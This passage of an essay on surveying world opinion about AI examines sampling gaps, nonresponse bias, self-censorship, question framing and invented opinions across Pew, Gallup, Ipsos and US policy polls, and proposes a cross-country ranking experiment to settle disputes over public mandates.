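The surest way to narrow the range is to ask some offline people the same question. Even with only 200 face-to-face interviews of randomly selected offline adults, researchers could estimate this group's views to within about seven percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if the interviewers visited only a few villages.

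### What happened with vaccine surveys

American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a rare case in which a large sample's error can be measured, because health authorities also counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Valerie Bradley and colleagues, compared three surveys with the official figures for adults who had received a first dose.

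A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. Both had tiny margins of error. A survey by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents a week, but its estimates were reliable. Ipsos had recruited its panel through randomly selected postal addresses and gave internet access to members who lacked it.

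The Facebook survey could not reach people who did not use Facebook, but poor coverage was only part of the problem. The Census Bureau sampled from a list of addresses covering nearly the whole country, and weighted its results by education and race as well as age and sex. But very few of the people it contacted responded, and those who did were more likely to have had the vaccine.

Bradley and colleagues explained the errors with a formula by one of their number, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

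Error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of respondents, and ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey. The term σ measures how divided the population is, and is about 0.49 if 60% are vaccinated. For about 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error.

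A pollster could not detect a correlation this weak without an official count to compare with. In a random sample, ρ arises only by chance and shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. In the Facebook survey, it came from who used Facebook and who chose to answer, so collecting more responses did not remove it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 respondents could give an estimate no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people.

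An AI poll will not necessarily be off by 17 points, since people who liked following health advice may have been especially willing to fill in a health survey. But people who like technology may also be especially willing to join an online panel. The Melbourne survey's 48,000 respondents make its comparisons between small groups somewhat more trustworthy, but don't show that it represents people who never join panels.

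### Places interviewers do not visit

Pew and Gallup reach many of the people online panels miss. For its 2025 survey in India, Pew interviewed 3,545 adults in 12 languages, visiting homes in 350 randomly selected villages and urban wards (Pew Research Center, *Country-Specific Methodology*, 2025). Pew again used face-to-face interviews in India and Pakistan in 2026 (Gubbala and Miner, *Methodology*, 2026).

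Such surveys also have gaps, but the pollsters describe them. In India, Pew left out five small northeastern states and two island groups, which together have less than 1% of the population. In Turkey, it avoided areas damaged by the 2023 earthquake. In Nigeria, it left out the states of Adamawa, Borno and Yobe, along with disputed parts of Taraba, because of insecurity.

Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists the same exclusions for Nigeria in 2024 and puts them at about 7% of the population. Including these people could shift a national result by at most seven points, and probably by much less. But if Pew skipped those areas again in 2026, including them could easily have reversed the one-point lead it found in Nigeria for those expecting AI to create jobs.

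Other countries have far larger gaps. Gallup's 2024 survey excluded areas with about 30% of Ethiopia's population, 23% of Chad's and Mali's, 19% of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's and 18% of Burkina Faso's. If 60% of people in the covered parts of Ethiopia felt positive about AI, the national figure could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

War and remoteness cause most of these exclusions, so the missing people are often poor, rural or living under armed groups. They may have good reason to worry about AI in weapons or surveillance, or they may have more urgent concerns. Gallup has also left out places that interviewers could reach only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. Occasionally a survey misses rich people instead. In Singapore in 2006, interviewers could not get into some condominiums, whose residents made up as much as 12% of the population.

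Gallup says its global surveys cover more than 98% of the world's adults. This fairly describes the countries it has surveyed over the years, but it does not mean that 98% of adults could have been selected in any one year.

### The World Risk Poll

Before 2026, the World Risk Poll came closest to a global sample of opinion on AI. Gallup conducts the poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2019, interviewers asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, including China and many low-income countries, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions.

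Lisa-Maria Neudert, Aleksi Knuutila and Philip Howard analyzed the answers in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020). In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49% expected AI to be mostly harmful, compared with 47% in North America, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. In China, 59% expected AI to be mostly helpful and 9% mostly harmful. Executives and professionals were more hopeful than manual and service workers, so a panel with too many professionals could make the public look more hopeful than it is.

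Latin America's result is surprising because online polls often find optimism there. The samples may partly explain the difference, since Ipsos's respondents in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru are better connected than most people in those countries. But the questions also differed, and opinion may have changed in the years between the surveys.

When Gallup repeated the question in 121 countries in 2021, 39% of people expected AI to mostly help, 28% expected it to mostly harm, and the remaining third chose neither answer or did not know.

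The World Risk Poll shows that it is possible to ask nearly the whole world about AI. But its results predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many respondents would have had to imagine the machines they were asked about. A government that cited the results now as evidence of what people want would be relying on opinions about a technology that has since changed greatly. The results are more useful as a baseline for measuring changes in opinion, if a pollster asks the same question again.

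### People who may not speak freely

Even when pollsters can reach people in an authoritarian state, respondents may suspect that the government will see their answers. An interviewer who comes to someone's home also knows where that person lives.

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their views. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see, for example, three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with a fourth, sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one, though the researchers don't know any individual's answer.

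Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments online in China for *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019). Support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower in the list experiments than when people answered directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70% in list experiments.

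Fear does not always distort answers this much. Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists in Russia in early 2015 and concluded in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) that support for Vladimir Putin was about 80%, only slightly lower than when people were asked directly. They found larger gaps in later experiments but warned that lists can also make harmless opinions look less common than they are, perhaps because people lose count or answer carelessly. Self-censorship in China could therefore be smaller than 25 points.

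List experiments are also imprecise, so they would be a poor way to detect small differences of opinion about AI. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, the margin of error is typically around 11 points, compared with about three for a direct question.

The experiments in China and Russia were about leaders and parties, and people are probably less afraid to say that chatbots worry them. Fear is more likely to distort answers when a question involves the government. Chinese respondents in Li's survey trusted their own government to regulate AI more than they trusted the American one. Most of them may sincerely think so, but fear could have inflated the result. The Chinese government also treats leadership in AI as a national goal, so support for slowing development might come across as criticism of its policy.

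Self-censorship matters more when a poll is used to claim public consent than when it is used to forecast a market. A company that asks how many people will buy its software can check the answers against sales. But if respondents are afraid to oppose their government's plans for AI, the government cannot use their answers to show that they freely support those plans, however many say yes.

### People whom adult polls leave out

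More than two billion people are under 18, and the main AI polls include very few of them. Today's children will probably live with the consequences of decisions about AI for longer than the adults who answer these polls.

A campaigner who uses polls of adults to report what humanity wants leaves out children, who make up over a quarter of the world's population. A 12-year-old's interest in how AI changes schools or first jobs may differ from a 60-year-old's. Elections also exclude children, but few people think this makes elections worthless, and parents and other adults can take children's interests into account.

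Pollsters can question at least older children. For the first *Peoples' Climate Vote* in 2021, the United Nations Development Programme placed its questions in mobile games and received answers from more than half a million people under 18. Of these, 69% considered climate change a global emergency, compared with 58% of people over 60. People who play mobile games are an unusual sample at any age, so the survey is better evidence that pollsters can reach children than of what children think.

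Adult samples also leave out prisoners, people in nursing homes and, in Gallup's case, soldiers. They can miss migrants who don't speak an interview language. In Bahrain, Gallup's 2024 survey included only foreigners who could complete the interview in Arabic, English or Hindi. These groups are small in most countries, but some are unusually exposed to decisions about AI. Prison authorities can impose surveillance software that inmates cannot refuse, and soldiers may have to fight alongside autonomous weapons.

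### What Gallup's 140 countries could settle

The 37 countries in Diego-Rosell may not be representative of the rest of Gallup's survey. In 2024 Gallup interviewed people in France and Germany in May and June but did not finish interviewing in Chad, Ethiopia or Nigeria until November. If it followed a similar schedule in 2026, results published in September would include few of the poorest African countries. The finding that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 92% of countries could therefore change considerably once the remaining countries are added.

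The full data should show whether people in low-income countries are as hopeful about AI as people in many middle-income ones. They could also show how inaccurate online panels are, because in much of the world Gallup interviews people with and without internet access in the same survey. Gallup could calculate the offline share in the coverage formula instead of guessing it. In a country where 65% of adults are offline, a sample of 1,000 would include about 650 of them, enough to estimate their views to within about four percentage points before allowing for uneven weights. Ipsos and other companies could then use the results to correct their own panels.

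Some people are missing from the answers even though an interviewer reached them. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that Gallup skips the questions on use and attitudes for people who have not heard of AI. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of denominator important. If 30% of a country's adults have never heard of AI and 60% of the rest say they feel hopeful, only 42% of all adults have said they feel hopeful.

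Gallup's 2024 survey may also be missing China and India, the largest gap in the country list. Gallup's January 2025 record of the survey lists neither, although Gallup may have added late results afterward. A survey of 140 countries that excluded both would still leave out more than a third of the world's adults.

Even a complete survey would not settle the dispute over slowing AI. The questions Lau and Nugroho describe cover awareness, use and feelings, so the answers could show that a farmer in Malawi is worried about AI, but not whether she wants anyone to stop building it.

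## How far question wording changes the result

Poll results depend on the questions asked, even if everyone in the population is interviewed. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when the wording, answer options or context of a question changes people's answers while the subject stays the same. In polls on AI, framing effects can be large enough to determine whether a majority supports a ban, but they do not make every result arbitrary.

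### Why Pew and Gallup reached opposite headlines

Lippert's pessimistic headline, about jobs, and Diego-Rosell's optimistic one, about feelings, each describe 34 of 37 countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the exceptions in Pew's survey were Nigeria, Thailand and the Philippines, the last two because more people there chose "not sure".

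Pew's headline came from its question about jobs, while Gallup asked about awareness, use, feelings, trust and expected impact. Gault reports that Gallup's trust question covered only whether people trust AI to give accurate information. Gallup's respondents were also more hopeful about themselves than about their countries. According to Chalfant, in 25 countries most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but in only 18 did most of them expect it to be good for their country. Pew's headline question was about the country, which people are less hopeful about.

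Pew's result is also less sweeping than its headline. TechSpot reports medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 13% for little difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% for "not sure". In a country with exactly these results, a journalist who left out the "not sure" answers could report that 68% expected fewer jobs (46 ÷ (46 + 13 + 9)), although only 46% of the people interviewed said so.

Pew's question about concern and excitement is closer to Gallup's question about feelings, and the answer format matters most in this comparison. Pew asks people which of the two feelings is stronger, though they can say both are equal. Gallup asked separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry, so one person could say yes to several.

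The same people can appear more hopeful than worried about AI, or the reverse, depending on how a poll words its question. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 25 feel only hopeful, 15 feel only worried and 60 feel both. If a poll asks about each feeling separately, 85 say they are hopeful and 75 say they are worried. If the poll instead asks which feeling is stronger, 25 of the 60 who feel both might choose worry and 35 might call it a tie, which would make 40 people mainly worried and 25 mainly hopeful. This much overlap is realistic because Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

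The contrast also appears within a single country, so the surveys' different country lists can't fully explain it. In 2026 Pew found that 50% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in Canada, even though Canadians were among the most worried in its survey. In the United States, though, both pollsters found more negative than positive views.

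Gallup found more negative than positive feelings in only two other places, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may bring it to a question about AI, and that Gallup can't separate that stress from feelings about AI in its data. A question about feelings may therefore partly measure how people's lives are going in general.

### Counting people who have not heard of AI

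Gallup used its awareness question as a filter, so people who had not heard of AI skipped the later questions about their feelings. Pew also asks how much people have heard about AI, but it apparently still includes those who know little, because it reports that in a few countries they were less likely to answer.

In the median country in Gallup's survey, 81% of people had heard of AI tools. If 60% of them felt positive about AI, the share of all adults who had expressed a positive feeling would be:

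0.81 × 60% = 48.6%, or about 49%

A journalist could report a comfortable majority of "adults who have heard of AI" even if slightly less than half of all adults gave a positive answer. If 81% of adults have heard of AI, about 62% of that group must feel positive to make a majority of all adults (50 ÷ 81). If only 60% have heard of it, the figure rises to 83%. Some of the 25 national majorities that Chalfant reports may therefore be majorities only of people who have heard of AI.

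Gallup's headline holds even though its filter excludes people who have never heard of AI. If 60% of adults who have heard of AI feel positive and 30% feel negative, the shares of all adults are 49% and 24%, so positive feelings still lead by two to one. Asking the excluded people would mostly produce nonattitudes, which are answers made up on the spot.

A filter that excludes people who have heard nothing about AI may also make the public look both more excited about AI and more pessimistic about jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. TechSpot reports that people who know more about AI are also more likely to expect job losses. The filter would have both effects only if these patterns extend to people who have heard nothing.

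### What Gallup learned from testing its questions

Lau and Nugroho describe how Gallup tested draft questions in November and December 2025 on 48 people, both AI users and non-users, in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Local interviewers explored how each person understood the questions and arrived at an answer. Interviews with so few people can uncover a misunderstanding but can't show how common it is.

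When interviewers asked what AI meant, participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the software businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called AI "ChatGPT" even when they had another tool in mind. Gallup tried defining AI as something that lets computers do what usually requires human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

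That definition is easier to understand but narrower. A Colombian who feels good about a chatbot that helps with homework has not expressed a view on superintelligence or on the software a bank uses to refuse loans. Naming different tools in different countries is also risky because people may respond to the company behind the tool.

Gallup also tested a question that made people choose whether AI left them more hopeful or more worried about the future. It drew more thoughtful answers than other general questions about AI, but many people resisted the choice. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant was not personally worried but feared for people starting their careers. One South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people because it knows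 their weaknesses. Another Indian participant thought AI could be dangerous now but might improve.

Gallup replaced the question with the separate yes-or-no questions. These record mixed feelings better but don't show which feeling is stronger. The Indian woman would count as both hopeful and worried, as would someone who was 30% hopeful and 70% worried. Neither Gallup's format nor Pew's is neutral, and a pollster could use both in the same survey.

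The interviews led to changes in other questions too. "Daily" proved too broad an answer for how often people used AI, because those who used it once a day felt very differently about it from those who used it many times a day. Gallup also found that many people who had never used AI gave reasoned answers, though it planned to keep checking how well they understood the questions.

### One country, several majorities

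The many US polls on AI in 2026 show how much question wording can change results within a single country. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. Most of its policy questions offered a choice between two positions, and support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative. The ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 45 points (66% to 21%) but beat no regulation by 46 (63% to 17%). Mandatory standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

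In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options on the pace of development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization.

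| Source | Choice offered | Result | Interest of the pollster or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | Think tank that favors stronger oversight |
| AI Policy Institute | Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | Same |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | Same |
| Common Dreams | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support | Progressive news site, politically close to the bill's authors |
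| CBS News | Pace of development | Slow it but do not stop it | Broadcaster that needs newsworthy results |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace | 30% stop, 47% slow down | University that gains publicity from its polls |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% | News agency and research organization |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of Americans chose to slow AI down and 30% chose to stop it. A campaigner could report that 77% want AI slowed or stopped, while a company could report that 70% did not choose to stop it. If Quinnipiac had left out "slow down", support for stopping could have been anywhere from 30% to 77%, depending on how the 47% answered instead.

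The Associated Press question measured something different, since a person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown because China might take the lead.

### How a proposal wins alone and loses to an alternative

A majority can prefer a ban to no regulation but prefer another policy to the ban. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters rank safety standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Another 20 rank the ban first and standards second, and the remaining 20 rank no regulation first and standards second. The ban beats no regulation by 80 to 20 and loses to standards by 80 to 20, without anyone changing their mind or misunderstanding the options.

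The AI Policy Institute's results fit this pattern. If every respondent answered both questions about the ban, at least 29% (63 + 66 − 100) must have preferred the ban to no regulation but standards to the ban. The institute interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules.

Its questions on data centers show the effect even more clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative was a local data center with no special rules for AI, 57% wanted the ban. When the alternative came with safeguards, 38% wanted the ban and 47% preferred to allow the data center. But the safeguards included job protections such as retraining, so the 19-point drop does not show how much of the ban's support came from concern about safety.

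If a pollster describes only one proposal and asks whether people support or oppose it, they must supply the alternative themselves. The 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar bill may have assumed that Congress would otherwise do nothing. If so, that level of support is unsurprising, given that 63% preferred a ban to no regulation. It does not show that the bill's supporters would choose it over mandatory safety tests. A bill also combines several measures, so someone who wants a pause but dislikes the ban on superintelligence has to give one answer for the whole bill.

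Whoever chooses the alternatives in a poll question can often determine which one wins, and this matters for any claim to a mandate. Legislators can do the same when they decide which proposals come to a vote, but other members can usually propose an amendment.

### The sponsor's choice of words

The AI Policy Institute had an interest in showing that voters want binding rules, and its wording probably helped produce that result. It described standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and described no regulation as making users solely responsible for illegal activity. The institute explains that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. An AI company would probably have chosen a different objection, such as the risk that safety tests would delay a cancer drug.

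Google, which sells AI, made innovation sound more attractive than regulation in its 21-country survey, and 58% of respondents preferred innovation. The question offered innovation in science and medicine as one option. It described regulation as "protecting industries", without mentioning patients or workers. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters to choose between a focus on safety review and one on AI's opportunities, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose opportunities. The surveys also polled different populations, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

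Google found that 74% of people in its survey were confident in technology companies to oversee AI, while Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People outside the United States may be more trusting, but the wording also differs. "Technology companies" brings to mind familiar phones and search engines, while "leaders of AI companies" brings to mind a few very rich people.

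### Agreeing, forbidding and not allowing

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. Other people, chosen at random, heard the opposite statement, and about 57% agreed with it. A poll's sponsor could therefore have claimed majority support for either statement.

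The AI Policy Institute used agree-or-disagree statements for its most striking results. It found that 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, probably inflated these figures but can't fully account for them. If 20 of every 100 respondents would agree with anything, 66 of the other 80, or about 83%, still wanted an off switch.

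Smaller majorities are much less secure. Ipsos found that 54% of people agreed that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives. If 10% of people agree with every statement, only 44 of the other 90 in every 100, or 49%, meant it. Comparisons between countries may also be unreliable, because the tendency to agree varies by country.

Online panels that anyone can join may make the problem worse, since some members click through the questions to finish quickly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes a poll from such a panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and found 3%. The AI Policy Institute also used panels that anyone can join, though it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

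A statement can also contain two claims. The institute found that 84% agreed with a single statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A person who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it could not express that view by agreeing or disagreeing.

Questions that seem to mean the same thing can also produce very different results. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. He asked others whether the country should forbid such speeches, and only 46% said it should. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap in the 1970s. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz attributed the gap to people who don't feel strongly about the issue. To them, both forbidding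 and allowing sound like taking a stand, so they answer no to either question.

If opinion on superintelligence behaves the same way, both sides will find it harder to claim a mandate. Campaigners for a ban need people to say that governments should forbid superintelligence, while companies that claim public permission need them to say that governments should allow it. In Roper's results, 46% would forbid the speeches and 21% would allow them, so neither position had a majority.

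### Whether translated questions mean the same thing

A translated question can keep its meaning and still produce answers that are not comparable across countries. Gary King and colleagues showed this in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in their government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years. The researchers also asked respondents to rate imaginary characters with different amounts of influence. Chinese respondents had a lower standard for "some say", and after the researchers corrected for this, Mexicans ranked higher.

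People in different countries may also apply different standards to words like "worried" and "concerned". A Japanese respondent and a Brazilian respondent could feel equally uneasy about AI, but one might call it slight worry and the other great worry. Pollsters could check for this by asking all respondents to rate how worried the same imaginary people are, such as a translator who fears losing her job to AI and a student who has read one alarming article.

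The language of an interview can also influence answers. Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits (2017) randomly assigned people who spoke both Estonian and Russian to be interviewed in one of the two languages. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no separate future tense, were more supportive of policies whose benefits would come later. The researchers attributed this to grammar, though each language may also have reminded people of a different political community. Many AI poll questions, including Pew's on jobs, concern the future, so similar effects are possible.

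Pollsters who work in dozens of languages can't test every pair this way. But a difference of four or five points between countries is weak evidence of a difference in opinion, even when sampling error can't explain it.

### Experiments on AI

The clearest evidence of a framing effect comes from experiments that give randomly chosen people different versions of the same question. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same decision-making system to some people as artificial intelligence and to others as an algorithm, a computer program or something else. The name changed how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

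Michael Horowitz (2016) tested American opinion on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The subject is unusually close to the dispute over mandates because some campaigners argued that public opposition made these weapons unlawful under the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience in the laws of war. Earlier polls had found widespread opposition, but their questions did not mention what enemies might do. Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

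Poll results on a superintelligence ban could be just as sensitive to wording. A person may support a ban that applies to every country but oppose one that applies only to their own, so if the question doesn't mention other countries, respondents have to guess which kind it means. Roser notes that even Pew changed its wording slightly over time. In 2021 it defined AI briefly and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so part of the rise in American concern since then could reflect the new wording.

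Researchers have rarely tested different wordings of an AI policy question in several countries at once, so it is unclear whether Indians or Nigerians would respond to a mention of a rival's progress as Americans did.

### Preferences that survive different wordings

A defender of the polls can reply that wording changes the size of a result far more often than its direction. Roser tested this by collecting five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples. Pew asked about concern and excitement, Quinnipiac about good and harm in people's daily lives, and Ipsos about whether AI was good or bad for society. In every survey, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

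The lead of negative over positive views varied a great deal. In Pew's June poll, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's poll and 61% in Quinnipiac's. A writer can safely report that more Americans are negative than positive, but not that either ratio is the true one.

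American support for some kind of safety requirement holds up just as well when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different wordings and found support between 59% and 78%, always at least two and a half times the opposition. One sponsor wrote all eight versions, so Quinnipiac's poll is useful confirmation. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. It mentioned a tradeoff in the question, sampled people at random and had no obvious stake in the answer.

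Pollsters also find a preference for keeping AI under human control whenever they ask about it. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to ensure human control, while about half thought the same of promoting innovation. But hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control, so the result is weak evidence of what people would give up to prevent it.

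Americans fairly consistently favor slowing AI down, however the question is worded, but support for stopping or banning it ranged from 21% to 68%, depending on the question and the alternatives offered. A government that imposed safety tests could cite American opinion with some confidence, but one that banned advanced AI could cite majority support from only some polls.

Far fewer preferences have held up worldwide under different question wordings. Surveys repeatedly find that people in rich countries are more worried about AI than people elsewhere, even when the questions differ. But whether the world as a whole appears optimistic depends heavily on the question. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 59% of respondents in a 2025 global survey thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In Pew's survey the same year, a median of 16% across countries were mainly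 excited about AI in daily life.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A pollster could settle much of the uncertainty about question wording by asking people in countries such as Brazil, India, Nigeria and the United States to rank the same policies. The list should include the current rules, mandatory safety tests, a temporary pause and a ban on superintelligence, with "don't know" as an answer. The rankings would show which policy people prefer to each of the others, so a sponsor could not make one look the most popular by leaving out an alternative.

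A pollster should randomly split each national sample, asking half whether their government should forbid superintelligence and the other half whether it should allow it. In a separate random split, the pollster could tell some people that all the major powers would follow the same rule, and others that a rival would keep developing superintelligence. The pollster would ask everyone whether they had heard of AI but exclude nobody based on their answer, so that researchers could calculate the results with and without people who had not. In India and Nigeria, the pollster could randomly assign people who speak two of the survey's languages to answer in one of them.

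A national sample of 1,000 would be large enough to detect the bigger effects. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between two wordings is:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 500 + 0.25 / 500) = 0.062, or ±6.2 percentage points

A wording effect as large as the 19 points in the data center questions would be easy to detect. Comparing the effect in Brazil with the effect in India is harder because the margin of error grows to about ±8.8 points. The pollster would need larger samples to find small differences between countries.

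People who want opposite results should write the survey questions together. Google and the Future of Life Institute, which each found a mandate in its own survey, could agree on the wording of every question and publish all the answers. If mandatory tests were then more popular than both the current rules and a ban in every country and with every version of the questions, neither organization could attribute the result to the wording.

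## What respondents know and what changes when they learn more

Many respondents would be ranking policies they had never considered even if Google and the Future of Life Institute agreed on every word of the questionnaire. A farmer in Kenya can tell a pollster they prefer a ban on superintelligence to mandatory safety tests without having heard of either before. Such answers may only add noise to a poll, or they may bias its result.

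### Hearing about AI, using it and understanding it

In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. People in richer countries had generally heard more, but the share was 52% in France and 30% in Spain. Differences within countries were also large. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over, and in Hungary, 49% of men had, compared with 27% of women.

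Poushter and colleagues found that India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. They also found that 89% of Indian adults trusted India to regulate it effectively, so at least 39% (89 − 50) expressed this trust without saying that they had heard of AI. These respondents may have had general confidence in their government, which is a real opinion but doesn't show that they approve of an AI policy.

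According to Lippert, awareness has grown since then. Pew's 2025 medians for "a lot" and "a little" add up to 81%, the same as Gallup's 2026 median for having heard of AI tools. The match is partly luck, because the two surveys covered different countries and medians can't strictly be added.

Far fewer people use AI regularly than have heard of it. Gault reports that a median of 43% in Gallup's survey used AI tools daily, compared with 81% who had heard of them. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, another quarter used them less often and half did not use them at all. Pew's figures cover only chatbots, which may partly explain why its share of daily users is lower.

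People can also use AI without understanding it. In December 2022, Pew tested whether about 11,000 Americans could recognize AI in six everyday uses, such as product recommendations and spam filters, and only 30% got all six right. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts which words should come next.

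Someone who mistakenly thinks of AI as a database has little reason to fear losing control of it, and may dismiss a question about extinction as science fiction. None of the main multi-country polls tested whether respondents understood what superintelligence would be or why some researchers expect it to be hard to control.

People don't need technical knowledge to have a valid opinion about a risk. A family can object to living beside a nuclear reactor without knowing how one works, though they need to know that it's a reactor. Respondents could likewise reasonably oppose superintelligence without being able to explain how developers train a model, but they would need to know that the question wasn't about ChatGPT.

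### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse was the first to show how many survey answers might be nonattitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

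Converse distinguished changes of opinion from guessing by comparing answers the same people gave two years apart and four years apart. If opinions were gradually changing, the answers four years apart should match less well. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, both sets matched about equally well. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of people had a firm opinion on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random.

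Christopher Achen disputed this in 1975 after reanalyzing the same interviews, and blamed vague questions for much of the inconsistency. Once he corrected for unreliable measurement, people's opinions looked much more stable. Both explanations could apply to AI. Someone who answers "more concerned" in March and "more excited" in June may have no real opinion, or may have been thinking of deepfakes the first time and of their doctor's new scanner the second.

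Outside the United States, Pew and Gallup generally interview new people for each survey, so they can't tell how many Indians or Brazilians would give the same answer twice. They could find out fairly cheaply by calling a few hundred respondents back after a month.

George Bishop and colleagues tested more directly for invented opinions. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), interviewers asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, but fewer than one in ten did when interviewers first asked whether they had one. When *The Washington Post* asked about the same law in 1995, 43% of respondents gave an opinion.

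Many of these respondents probably assumed that a pollster would only ask about a real law and tried to infer from its name what it did, so they weren't necessarily lying or foolish. Respondents who have never heard of a proposed AI treaty can similarly infer what it would do from a pollster's description. Their answers may show which descriptions people find appealing, but a government shouldn't expect those answers to stay the same once an opposing campaign begins.

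### When errors cancel out and when they don't

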